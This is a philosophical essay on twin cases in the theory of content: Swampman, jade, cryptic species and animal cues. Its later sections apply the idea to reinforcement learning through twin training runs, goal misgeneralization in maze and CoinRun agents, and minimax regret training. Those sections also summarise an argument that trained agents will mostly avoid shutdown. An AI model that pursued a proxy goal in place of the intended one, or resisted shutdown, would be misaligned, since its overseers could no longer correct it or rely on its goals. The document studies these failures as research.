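Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts, since Davidson's own family wouldn't notice if Swampman took his place. Fodor agreed with them. In a passage that Aydede quotes, he wrote that Swampman, like Davidson, thinks that water is wet and that it's Wednesday, because "it's the counterfactuals that count for content".

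Defenders of teleological theories have several replies. Neander argued that things in nature as intricate as Swampman's eyes always result from some process of design, so people credit his eyes with a function out of habit. In Dretske's form of this reply, described in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car. The copy matches the original except that its fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed to do its job, even though it is tempting to call it broken.

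Millikan and Neander also argued that the intuition about Swampman may be false, just as it was false, though natural to think in 1700, that there could be water without H2O. David Papineau replied that a teleological theory is about thinkers in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute it. His reply resembles Fodor's claim that psychologists can ignore twins, and it is open to a similar challenge, since some critics believe that there are actual cases like Swampman's.

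Other philosophers still appeal to function but don't define it by history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes might have a function from the start.

Swampman, the duplicate of Davidson created by lightning, would do whatever Davidson would do in his place, so we can predict his behaviour without knowing his origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he trivially has all of Davidson's narrow content. On teleological theories, he lacks ordinary content, which can be true or false. So history adds a standard by which a thought can be mistaken, but it doesn't help predict behaviour once we know what is inside the subject.

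Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply these ideas to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the proposal that large AI models develop increasingly similar internal states because they are all approximating the same reality. The main evidence is that different models tend to treat the same inputs as similar. They object that this can't show what the models represent, because a state that correlates with dogs may also correlate with whatever the model misclassifies as dogs. They note that language models, like Swampman, did not evolve, so it is hard to give them any content on a theory that relies only on evolution. They find Nicholas Shea's theory more useful. Shea thinks that Swampman would have no settled content at first but could acquire it by learning from success and failure, and a model might acquire content in the same way.

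### Requiring both history and dispositions

History seems to matter to content in Twin Earth cases but not in the Swampman case. Prinz's theory, which Artiga (2012) discusses, is meant to accommodate both intuitions. On this theory, a concept is about dogs only if dogs are what would cause it in nearby possible worlds and a dog first gave rise to it.

The historical condition would separate the jade villages. Either mineral would cause a villager's concept of jade, but only jadeite gave rise to the concept in one village, and only nephrite in the other. Swampman is a harder case for the theory. Prinz hoped that the appeal to possible causes would resolve it, but a bolt of lightning gave rise to all of Swampman's concepts.

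Fodor had also experimented with a historical condition around 1990, when he still believed in narrow content. By 1994 he had given up both because he thought twin cases didn't matter. If twin cases persist, he seems to need both again. He needs the historical condition to explain why one village's thoughts are about jadeite and the other's about nephrite. Since the villages' thoughts then differ in content, he needs narrow content to cover them with a single law.

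### The dilemma

Fodor wanted a psychology that didn't need narrow content and wasn't threatened by twin cases. But if a theory of content allows the thoughts of some duplicates to differ, twin cases are possible, and a broad psychology depends on their being rare. If the theory rules out such differences, content depends only on what is inside the subject, which is how philosophers define narrow content.

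Neither option clearly defeats Fodor's position, which required only that twins be rare. He might also have accepted the content that Aydede describes, which is less obscure than the old function because it is about real liquids and can be true or false. But he would then have had to give up the claim, which he still made in 1994, that Oscar and Twin Oscar think about different things. Segal, who holds that concepts such as water have narrow content, can accept this consequence more easily.

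Theories between these extremes still face the dilemma, but they affect how many twins there are. If a theory counts only the causes a person could really meet, neighbouring villages share a content and isolated ones do not. The neighbours' shared content isn't narrow, because it would change if the villages were cut off from each other. So a theory can hold that many apparent twins share a content without bringing back narrow content, as long as it lets some duplicates differ.

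As Aydede recommends, a psychologist could also use both kinds of content, the shared kind to predict behaviour and the local kind to explain success. This is probably the most sensible response, but it means giving up Fodor's claim that narrow content is superfluous.

Anyone who agrees with Putnam about Oscar must accept that twin cases are possible. How common they are depends largely on how often subjects who are internally alike have histories involving different kinds of things that look alike, and we can't work that out from a theory of content.

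## How often people and animals meet indistinguishable kinds

A real twin case needs two kinds of thing that look alike to some subjects. Those subjects must also live apart, so that one group has met only the first kind and the other only the second. If Putnam is right about Oscar, that is enough for the two groups' thoughts to differ in broad content. No two real people are alike in every internal respect, so a real case can require only that the relevant thoughts work the same way in both groups.

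A broad psychology is merely clumsy while each group stays with its own kind, as with the jade villages, but its predictions can be wrong when somebody meets the other kind. A psychologist who knows only that Oscar wants H2O might expect him to leave a glass of XYZ alone, but he will drink it. She can correct the prediction by adding that he will mistake XYZ for H2O, but this requires a fact about Oscar rather than his surroundings, namely which liquids he can tell apart.

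### Jade

Fodor accepted jade as a real case. According to the gemmologist Richard Hughes, the French chemist Alexis Damour made the first chemical analysis of nephrite in 1846. Many Chinese jades reached Europe after British and French armies sacked Beijing's Summer Palace in 1860. Damour found that the intensely green ones were chemically different from nephrite, and in 1863 he named the new mineral jadeite. *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* counts correct identification among the greatest problems in work on archaeological jades.

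Some peoples have known only one of the minerals. The Maya carved jadeite and the Māori of New Zealand carved nephrite, and for centuries neither could have come across the other's stone. They are about as close as real cases get to the two jade villages, although their ideas about jade must have differed in many other ways.

The blog post *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), which draws on Joseph LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, reports that Chinese buyers could tell jadeite from nephrite by touch. They had long prized nephrite and cared a great deal about whether a piece was genuine. When a large shipment of jadeite reached them late in the eighteenth century, they felt that it was not the stone they knew. They called it "new jade" and put it to much the same uses as nephrite. Putnam, by contrast, wrote that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two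 minerals.

A psychologist who described these buyers as wanting nephrite, and knew how much they cared about authenticity, would probably have expected them to reject the jadeite once they noticed the difference. A follower of Putnam could reply that the buyers gave the word a new meaning when jadeite arrived. But knowing that their earlier thoughts were about nephrite wouldn't have helped anyone predict that change. What they liked about the stone would have been more useful to know.

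Ordinary people seem to care about both hidden structure and appearance. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online, gave each one story about a substance or animal from Twin Earth, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. When a liquid looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical structure, 25 per cent gave Putnam's answer that it was not water, and 21 per cent said it was. The other 54 per cent said it was water in one sense but not another.

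That last option gave people an easy way to avoid choosing, but in a follow-up, people rated the two claims separately on a seven-point scale and on average agreed slightly with each. If many people's concepts work like this, a new look-alike may partly fit a concept they already have, and the difference in content between real twins is less sharp than in Putnam's story.

### Several species under one name

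Biologists call two species cryptic if they look so alike that people have classified them as one. They have found many cryptic species since DNA sequencing became cheap. For example, the mountain kingsnakes of northern and southern Arizona have the same red, black and pale stripes, and people long thought they were one species. Biologists used molecular data to separate them in 2011.

In 2026, Yinpeng Zhang and John Wiens published an estimate of how many genetic lineages there are per named vertebrate species. As Fräßdorf describes in *Invisible biodiversity*, they found 373 suitable studies that had used genetic data to distinguish species, covering 1,041 species that earlier biologists had defined by appearance. For each study, they divided the number of genetic lineages by the number of named species. With DNA from the cell nucleus, the average was between about 1.8 and 2.1 in each of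 the five largest groups: ray-finned fishes, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. DNA from mitochondria, which animals inherit only from their mothers, gave about 2.5.

A typical vertebrate name therefore covers about two lineages, where biologists had assumed one. The university's announcement, Chadwick (2026), *Study finds Earth may have twice as many vertebrate species*, is confusing because it also gives a figure of two unrecognised species for every recognised one. That would triple the total, but the ratios support doubling it. For insects, the review *Cryptic diversity begets challenges and opportunities in biodiversity research* (2025) gives an average of 3.1 cryptic species for each species defined by appearance.

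These figures may be too high. Biologists are more likely to sequence an animal if they suspect that its name covers several species, though Zhang told Chadwick that most researchers come across cryptic species as a by-product of other work. Distinct genetic lineages are also not always separate species. Earlier genetic work suggested that one Bornean frog might be as many as 18 species, but researchers who examined more than 13,000 genes accepted only six or seven, the Miami Herald reported. Even a cautious count leaves a very large number of look-alike kinds.

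In some cases, people in each place meet only one of the indistinguishable kinds, and in others they meet more than one. Vodă, Dapporto and colleagues (2015), in *Why Do Cryptic Species Tend Not to Co-Occur?*, studied two pairs of cryptic butterfly species around the western Mediterranean, sequencing DNA from nearly 600 specimens. Almost every island had one species from each pair, and none had both species of a pair. In both pairs, one species lives on Corsica and the other on Sardinia, just across a narrow strait.

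Suppose a Corsican child and a Sardinian child each learn a name for the small blue butterfly in the garden. Each has met only the species on their own island, and neither could tell the two species apart. On a causal theory of content, their thoughts are about different butterflies, although the children would behave exactly the same way on seeing either one. Fodor suggests that only the causes a person could really meet should count. On that view, the children's thoughts have the same content, because either child could travel to the other island and see the other species.

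Fodor could treat twin cases as mere exceptions only if they were unsystematic, so it matters why these butterfly species never share an island. Vodă and colleagues modelled the climate that suits each species and used its genetic history to estimate how far it can travel over the sea, but neither climate nor travel range fully explained the pattern. They propose that whichever species arrives first keeps the other out, partly because mating attempts between the two interfere with the newcomer's breeding. If so, a regular process keeps the look-alikes apart and produces twin cases wherever people stay on their own island.

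Other cryptic species live side by side. According to *Toward scalable species descriptions for dark taxa*, one skipper butterfly turned out to be ten species living in the same area, which researchers told apart by their DNA barcodes, the appearance of their caterpillars and the plants the caterpillars eat. The mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* turned out to be at least eight species. If someone grows up among such a mixture, their word covers all the kinds they have met, as "jade" does in Putnam's account, so they aren't one of the pair in a Twin Earth case.

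Confusing the two island children's butterflies doesn't lead to wrong predictions about the children, because nothing they do depends on the species. Such confusion matters more with the Chinese giant salamander, which biologists treated as one species throughout China until genetic work in 2018. Farmers bred the animals in large numbers, moved them between regions and released some into the wild, which mixed populations that had evolved separately for four to ten million years. Someone who thought a farmer in the Huangshan Mountains wanted to breed the local species and could recognise it would have wrongly expected him to keep other species out.

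### Mimics

In mimicry, one species gains protection by looking like another. *What is a species?* describes the African mocker swallowtail, a butterfly whose females come in several forms that resemble species from quite different groups. Many such mimics benefit because birds have learned that the model, the species being mimicked, tastes bad.

Mimicry also produces look-alike kinds, and in this case natural selection improves the resemblance over time. But selection usually works against the separation that a twin case needs. A mimic that spread far beyond the range of the species it resembles would lose its protection, because the birds there would have no reason to avoid it. So in most places where mimicry works, birds can meet both species.

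An individual bird may still have met only the model species and not its mimic. In experiments published in 1958, Jane Brower gave monarch butterflies to caged jays until they learned to refuse them. She then offered the jays viceroys, which look much like monarchs, and they generally refused these too. Jays with no experience of monarchs ate viceroys more readily. An observer who knew only that the trained jays avoided monarchs, and assumed they could tell monarchs from other butterflies, would have expected them to eat the viceroys.

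### The frog and the fly

Some animals respond to a simple cue that nearly always accompanies what they need. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One class of fibre responded strongly to a small dark object moving against the background. These fibres did not respond when the researchers moved a colour photograph of the frog's natural surroundings, but they responded vigorously to a fly-sized object moved across the photograph.

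The frog's behaviour fits these recordings. It will snap at a pellet that moves like an insect, but it can starve among dead flies because they don't move. In a pond this hardly matters, since most small, dark, moving things there are edible.

Philosophers disagree about what the frog's detector represents, mainly because of the pellet. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its detector represents flies, or food. If the detector represents small dark moving things, the frog has seen the pellet correctly and is just unlucky that it isn't food.

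Evolution doesn't obviously settle the question. Fodor argued that in a pond where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small dark moving things will catch the same meals, so natural selection would favour both equally. Among teleological theorists, Millikan would say the frog represents food, while Neander would say it represents a small dark moving thing. They agree on the biology but disagree about which part of it should determine content.

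"Small dark moving thing" is clearly the better description for predicting what the frog will pursue. Someone who expects it to pursue flies will wrongly predict that it ignores pellets and chases flies that keep still. "Food" better explains why frogs have such detectors at all.

The frog is not strictly a twin case, because the problem arises with a single frog. Two descriptions fit what it has always pursued. But it closely resembles a twin case, since a frog with the same detector whose ancestors had fed on some other small, dark, moving prey would snap at exactly the same things.

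### Cues that work better than the real thing

Nikolaas Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) studied newly hatched herring gulls. A chick begs for food by pecking at the end of its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch. The researchers held model heads in front of the chicks, changed one feature at a time and counted the pecks. A bill with no patch drew far fewer pecks than one with a red patch, but the colour of the head made little difference. They then tried a thin red rod with white bands near the tip. It looked nothing like a gull to a human, but the chicks pecked at it more than at a lifelike model of a parent's head.

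Biologists call objects like the rod supernormal stimuli, meaning artificial objects that trigger a response more strongly than natural ones do. Gerard Baerends and his colleagues found the same effect in adult gulls, which roll stray eggs back into the nest. The researchers placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the bird retrieved first. The gulls tended to choose the larger egg, even when it was bigger than any egg a gull could lay.

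Animals can also mistake one kind of thing for another outside experiments. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, bumpy glass resembles a female's wing cases. The researchers put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles.

A broad description fits these animals less well than it fits Oscar. Oscar treats XYZ just as he treats H2O, so at worst he fails to notice a substitution, but the chick prefers the rod to its parent. A psychologist who says that the chick wants its parent will be wrong about which object it chooses, and wrong in the same direction each time. She would do better to describe the cue, which in nature rarely appears except on a parent's bill.

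Gull chicks can get better at recognizing a parent with experience. In the 1960s, Jack Hailman found that newly hatched laughing gull chicks pecked readily at very simple models, while chicks that had spent about a week in the nest preferred models that looked more like a real parent.

### What protects people

People have much more varied experience than chicks do. They drink water, wash in it, boil it, freeze it and sail on it, and a substitute that passes one of these tests may fail another. Putnam makes this point about Archimedes and a metal that passed every test for gold available in ancient Greece. The metal might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporised at an unusual temperature. If Archimedes had watched these experiments, he could have concluded, even without knowing any modern chemistry, that the metal might not be gold.

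People can also use instruments to distinguish kinds that their senses can't. The common and soprano pipistrelles, two of Europe's small bats, look nearly identical, and scientists long took them for one species. But they call at different ultrasonic pitches, which people can study only with special equipment, and genetic analysis confirmed that they are separate species.

People can also rely on experts, as Putnam did for elms and beeches. But this helps only once an expert has found the difference and made it public, which can take a long time. Biologists had counted a second species as the red stingray for more than 160 years when researchers separated the two in 2025. Experts also often identify a lineage without formally describing it, which leaves the public with nothing to defer to. According to Fräßdorf, biologists had formally described only about 2 to 14 per cent of the cryptic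 lineages they had identified in the work that Zhang and Wiens reviewed.

Finally, people investigate when an action fails. If a batch of medicine doesn't work, a doctor may ask whether it is the same drug. This is probably closest to the mechanism Fodor left out. Like the police in his analogy, it operates in the present, and it explains why people generally discover the differences their success depends on.

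Inquiry tends to remove the confusions that cause trouble and leave the rest, so it explains much less about twins. Nothing goes wrong when Oscar drinks water or when Twin Oscar drinks XYZ, so neither has a reason to investigate. Likewise, a butterfly of the wrong species will never disappoint the Corsican child.

The salamanders show that a harmless confusion can become harmful when circumstances change. While people in each river system dealt only with the local animals, it made no difference that they couldn't have told them from the others. The damage began when farmers moved the animals, and because the farmers couldn't tell them apart, they had no warning. Fodor might answer that a confusion that causes no trouble can't matter to psychology either, but that is reasonable only as long as circumstances stay the same.

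These safeguards also don't protect anyone before the discovery. A chemist in 1750 had varied experience, some instruments and learned colleagues, but he had no XYZ to compare with his water. Comparison requires samples of both kinds, and in a twin case each side has only one kind. The safeguards therefore do more to end twin cases than to prevent them. Chinese buyers, for example, recognised jadeite as something new by its feel, but they could do so only after some had arrived.

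People also rely on misleading cues when better ones are available. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked physics undergraduates and advanced doctoral students to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

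Sorting physics problems by the objects in them is reasonable, because a textbook chapter may well pair inclined planes with one method repeatedly. A student who uses that method whenever she sees a slope will get the right answers until a problem with a slope needs a different one. Neural networks learn similar shortcuts, but the student will probably find out that hers is unreliable, because later chapters mix the problems up and someone marks her work.

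## How one training run can fit two different goals

Unlike the physics student, the maze program may never encounter a case that corrects it. If the cheese is always in the same corner, the program can treat the cheese and the corner as the same thing in every maze without losing any points.

### Two designers and one maze

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The program steers a mouse through a grid of walls. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the program gets one point and the episode ends. In the simplest version, the cheese is always in the top left corner.

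Suppose a second designer uses the same mazes but wants a program that goes to the corner. Her rule gives the point when the mouse first steps into the corner. The mouse can't reach the corner without reaching the cheese, so it earns the point on the same step under both rules. A mouse that runs out of time before getting there earns nothing under either rule. The designers therefore know before training starts that the two rules will always give the same rewards.

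Abdel Sadek and colleagues never trained a program on the corner reward, so the second designer is imaginary. But we can work out what she would get from how training works, which is by repeating three steps:

1. The program plays a batch of mazes, choosing its moves partly at random.
2. The computer records what the program observed, what it did and what reward it received.
3. A fixed procedure uses this record to change the weights slightly.

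Suppose both designers start from the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its apparently random choices. Their programs begin with the same weights, face the same mazes and make the same moves. These moves earn the same rewards, so the two records match and the first update changes both sets of weights in the same way. The same reasoning applies to every later update. In symbols, if w(k) is the weights after k updates, D(k) is the next record and U is the update procedure, then

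w(k+1) = U(w(k), D(k)).

If w(k) and D(k) are the same in both runs, so is w(k+1). The designers therefore end up with identical networks, even though one wanted a program that finds cheese and the other wanted one that finds corners. These are twin training runs, two runs with different reward rules that yield identical data and so identical networks.

The argument works only if the reward rule has no other way to affect the weights. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) similarly describes reward as something that shapes a network through its updates, rather than a goal the network automatically adopts. The argument also requires that the designers not intervene in the runs. If the first designer paused to try a few mazes with the cheese somewhere else and trained on the results, her network would no longer match the other one.

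*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) relies on the closely related fact that changing the rewards for situations an agent never visits does not change the rewards it received in training. The paper defines a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions in training the best ones available. Its example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the end of the level. The set for an agent trained on this game includes reward functions that reward getting the coin and others that reward reaching the end.

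So every training run has possible twins, since someone could always have written a different rule for situations that never came up. Nobody would have had a reason to write most of these rules. The cheese and corner goals are more troubling because a designer might sensibly want either.

Unlike Oscar and Twin Oscar, the twin programs have encountered exactly the same things. Their histories differ only in the rule, and the two rules differ only on mazes that neither program encountered. Whether this difference is enough to give them different broad goals depends on the theory of content.

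If it is enough, twin runs are a problem for Fodor even if nobody carries out the second one. He needed content and computation to go together in nearby worlds as well as the actual one, and a world where an engineer typed one line of code differently is very near.

### Getting exactly the same weights

Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee that two runs will be identical. *Reproducibility* (2018), by the developers of the machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that results may differ between machines or software versions even with identical seeds. Some operations can also give different results when repeated on the same machine.

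One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and a graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

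These differences can grow during training. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) used PPO, the algorithm Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the mouse, to train programs to choose Taiwanese shares. Across five runs from a single seed, returns relative to a benchmark differed by as much as 390 percentage points.

Engineers can remove this variation, though doing so usually slows training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two separate reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B, a language model, that produced identical training curves. Identical curves don't quite prove identical weights, but *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that when networks were trained twice on medical images, a digital fingerprint of all the weights matched exactly.

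Those two runs used the same hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every addition and of the training data. As a result, anyone can replay a step of their language model's training on a different kind of processor and get the same result to the last bit. Exact twin runs are therefore possible with real systems, although most engineers don't take the trouble to make their runs repeatable.

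Without these precautions, the two designers would probably get slightly different networks, but so would one designer who ran her program twice. The differences would come from rounding, not from whether the rule rewarded cheese or corners. Both designers would be equally likely to get any given network, so the weights would still carry no information about which rule was used.

### Mazes that separate the two goals

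In the strict twin case, the cheese is always in the corner during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider training in which it is occasionally elsewhere. They call each maze layout, with its starting positions, a level. They compare the intended reward function R, which here rewards reaching the cheese, with the proxy reward function P, which here rewards reaching the corner.

Let V(π, θ) be the total intended reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, with rewards counting for less the later they arrive. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a mouse that needs three steps to reach the cheese earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the first step carries no penalty. The best policy therefore takes a shortest path.

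A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for P is also best for R. A mouse that pursues the proxy goal perfectly then loses nothing by the intended goal, so training in that level gives it no reason to change. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for P falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than C:

V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C,

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If C is 0, every level is one or the other. If C is larger, some levels may be neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there costs something but not as much as C.

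A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because a shortest path to the cheese is also a shortest path to the corner. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there until time runs out. But if walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy gets zero reward under the intended goal, so all policies are equally good and the maze is non-distinguishing.

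Under this definition, a level counts as distinguishing if even one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal would do badly at the true goal, though others might do well. For example, if walls block the corner but not the cheese, every policy is equally good for the proxy goal. One of those policies avoids the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

The two designers' programs can receive different rewards even on non-distinguishing levels. Suppose the second designer also deducts a tenth of a point whenever the mouse bumps into a wall. A shortest path involves no bumps, so any policy that is best under her rule is still best for reaching the cheese. But an untrained mouse bumps into walls all the time, so the two programs would receive different rewards from the first few moves, and their weights would diverge. Having the same best policies on a level is therefore a weaker condition than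 giving equal rewards throughout it.

The last two quantities describe how often the two goals lead to different behavior. A share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, so the mouse rarely sees the cheese away from the corner until after training.

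If α is above zero, the two designers will almost certainly not get exact twins. With α at 0.01, a run of 1,000 randomly chosen mazes has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no distinguishing maze, and real runs use far more mazes. Once the mouse reaches the cheese in a distinguishing maze without having visited the corner, one designer's program gets a point and the other's does not. The two networks' weights then differ, and the difference may grow as the rounding errors did. The networks may still be near-twins that behave alike in nearly every maze, but Fodor's problem in its strict form is about exact duplicates.

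### A corner-seeker that passes its training

Training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average intended reward is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. They also scale rewards so that no policy can earn less than 0 or more than 1. Their Theorem 1 is that if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy with all three of these properties:

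- In training, it earns within ε of the best possible intended reward.
- In deployment, no policy does better by the proxy goal.
- In deployment, it falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than β × C.

They prove this by constructing such a policy. In every level it follows a plan that is best for the proxy goal, and in each C-distinguishing level it follows one that also loses more than C under the intended goal. A single policy can do this because it observes the level and can have a different plan for each.

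In training, the policy by definition loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share α of the levels, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than β × C.

Suppose that α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8:

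| | Share of distinguishing levels | Loss in each of them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |
| Deployment | 0.9 | more than 0.8 | more than 0.72 |

A designer who accepts any program within 0.02 of the best would accept this one, because it loses at most 0.01. In deployment it would earn less than 0.28, where the best possible is at most 1. The program is like a student who ignores a topic worth one per cent of the exam, passes easily, and then takes a job that is mostly about that topic.

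A stricter tolerance of 0.005 would have excluded this program, because its average loss in training is more than 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But if α is 0, as in the strict twin case, the corner-seeking policy loses nothing in training, so neither requiring a perfect score nor training for longer on the same kind of maze would rule it out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others. They prove that an acceptable corner-seeking policy exists, but not how likely training is to find it. A policy that always goes to the cheese is also acceptable, and in the example it gets slightly more reward in training.

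Estimating a likelihood takes further assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely. They then imagine an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. For any goal that makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to makes carrying on best, provided future rewards count for enough. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well.

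If there are n such states, there are n swaps for each goal that favours shutting down, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, the agent would avoid shutdown at least 90 per cent of the time. The counting is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that all goals in the set are equally likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that, in experiments with coloured shapes in mazes, agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour and kept some preferences from earlier training. A random draw of goals would not produce this pattern.

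### Searching for the worst maze

Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes includes no search for mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, so it has no equivalent of the police in Fodor's analogy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a form of training that adds this search.

The method uses regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets in a level than the best policy for that level would get. A second program, the adversary, chooses the mixture of levels that gives the current policy the most expected regret, and the designers look for a policy that minimises this maximum. This objective is called minimax expected regret.

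A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but its regret may exceed C in a C-distinguishing level. The adversary would therefore choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse would have to learn to go to the cheese. The designers don't need to know in advance that the corner is a possible proxy goal.

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible intended reward in deployment. A policy observes the level, so it can do the best thing in every level and have no regret in any of them. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε under any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment. With the numbers used earlier, the mouse would lose at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas the corner-seeker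 lost more than 0.72.

Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of the smallest worst-case regret. So designers who want protection against every change in that mixture between training and deployment must find a policy that meets this regret bound, whatever method they use.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can choose any level that will occur in deployment. If it can only choose from mazes with the cheese in the corner, it has nothing to find.
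- The reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. A designer who has only ever thought about cheese in corners may have written a rule that goes wrong when the cheese is elsewhere.
- The adversary really finds the worst mixture. If it only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short.
- The policy observes the whole level. If the mouse couldn't see where the cheese was, no policy could be best in every maze, and some regret would be unavoidable. The guarantee then weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture and that in deployment.

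Training must also succeed in finding a policy close to the minimax one, which current methods don't always do.

Under these assumptions, the imaginary second designer could also use the method, with the corner as her intended goal. Both adversaries would choose mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the two rules would give different rewards. The first designer would get a program that goes to the cheese and the second one that goes to the corner, so the programs would no longer be twins.

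### One dataset and several networks

In twin training runs, two reward rules lead to one network. One rule and one set of data can also lead to several different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

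Training data may leave open which of several rules a network should learn, and something arbitrary may then determine which one it does learn. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. Adding a second equation, such as x − y = 0, leaves only 5 and 5.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They trained networks repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The networks did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which check how a network behaves under particular changes. Networks that differed only in their seed could also learn different shortcuts.

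They distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure, illustrated by a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may have carried information missing from the rest of the image. In that case, any network with the best possible score on this data would have had to use them, and retraining from another seed wouldn't help. In an underspecified case, by contrast, a network that uses the right features can score just as well as one that doesn't, but nothing in training ensures that the designers get that network.

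The maze could be underspecified in this way. One seed might give the first designer a mouse that follows the cheese wherever it goes, and another seed a mouse that always runs to the corner. Both would do equally well as long as the cheese stayed in the corner. These two networks aren't duplicates, so they aren't a twin case. But a description based only on the reward rule can't distinguish them, and anyone who used that rule to predict where they would go once the cheese moved would be wrong about one of them.

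Moving the cheese often enough during training helps with both problems. The two designers' programs then receive different rewards, and a mouse that always runs to the corner scores worse than one that follows the cheese, regardless of seed.

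## What trained agents do when the two goals separate

How often the cheese has to move depends on the environment, and several research groups have tried to measure it. They train an agent where an intended goal and a proxy goal call for nearly the same behaviour, then test it where the goals separate. If the agent competently pursues the proxy goal there, they call this goal misgeneralization.

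### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin at the end of the level. Collecting the coin earns the only reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen, not to study proxy goals.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

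An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so its success rate can be misleading. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right, past the coin.

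Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm, then made the coin invisible during testing. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they had probably been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

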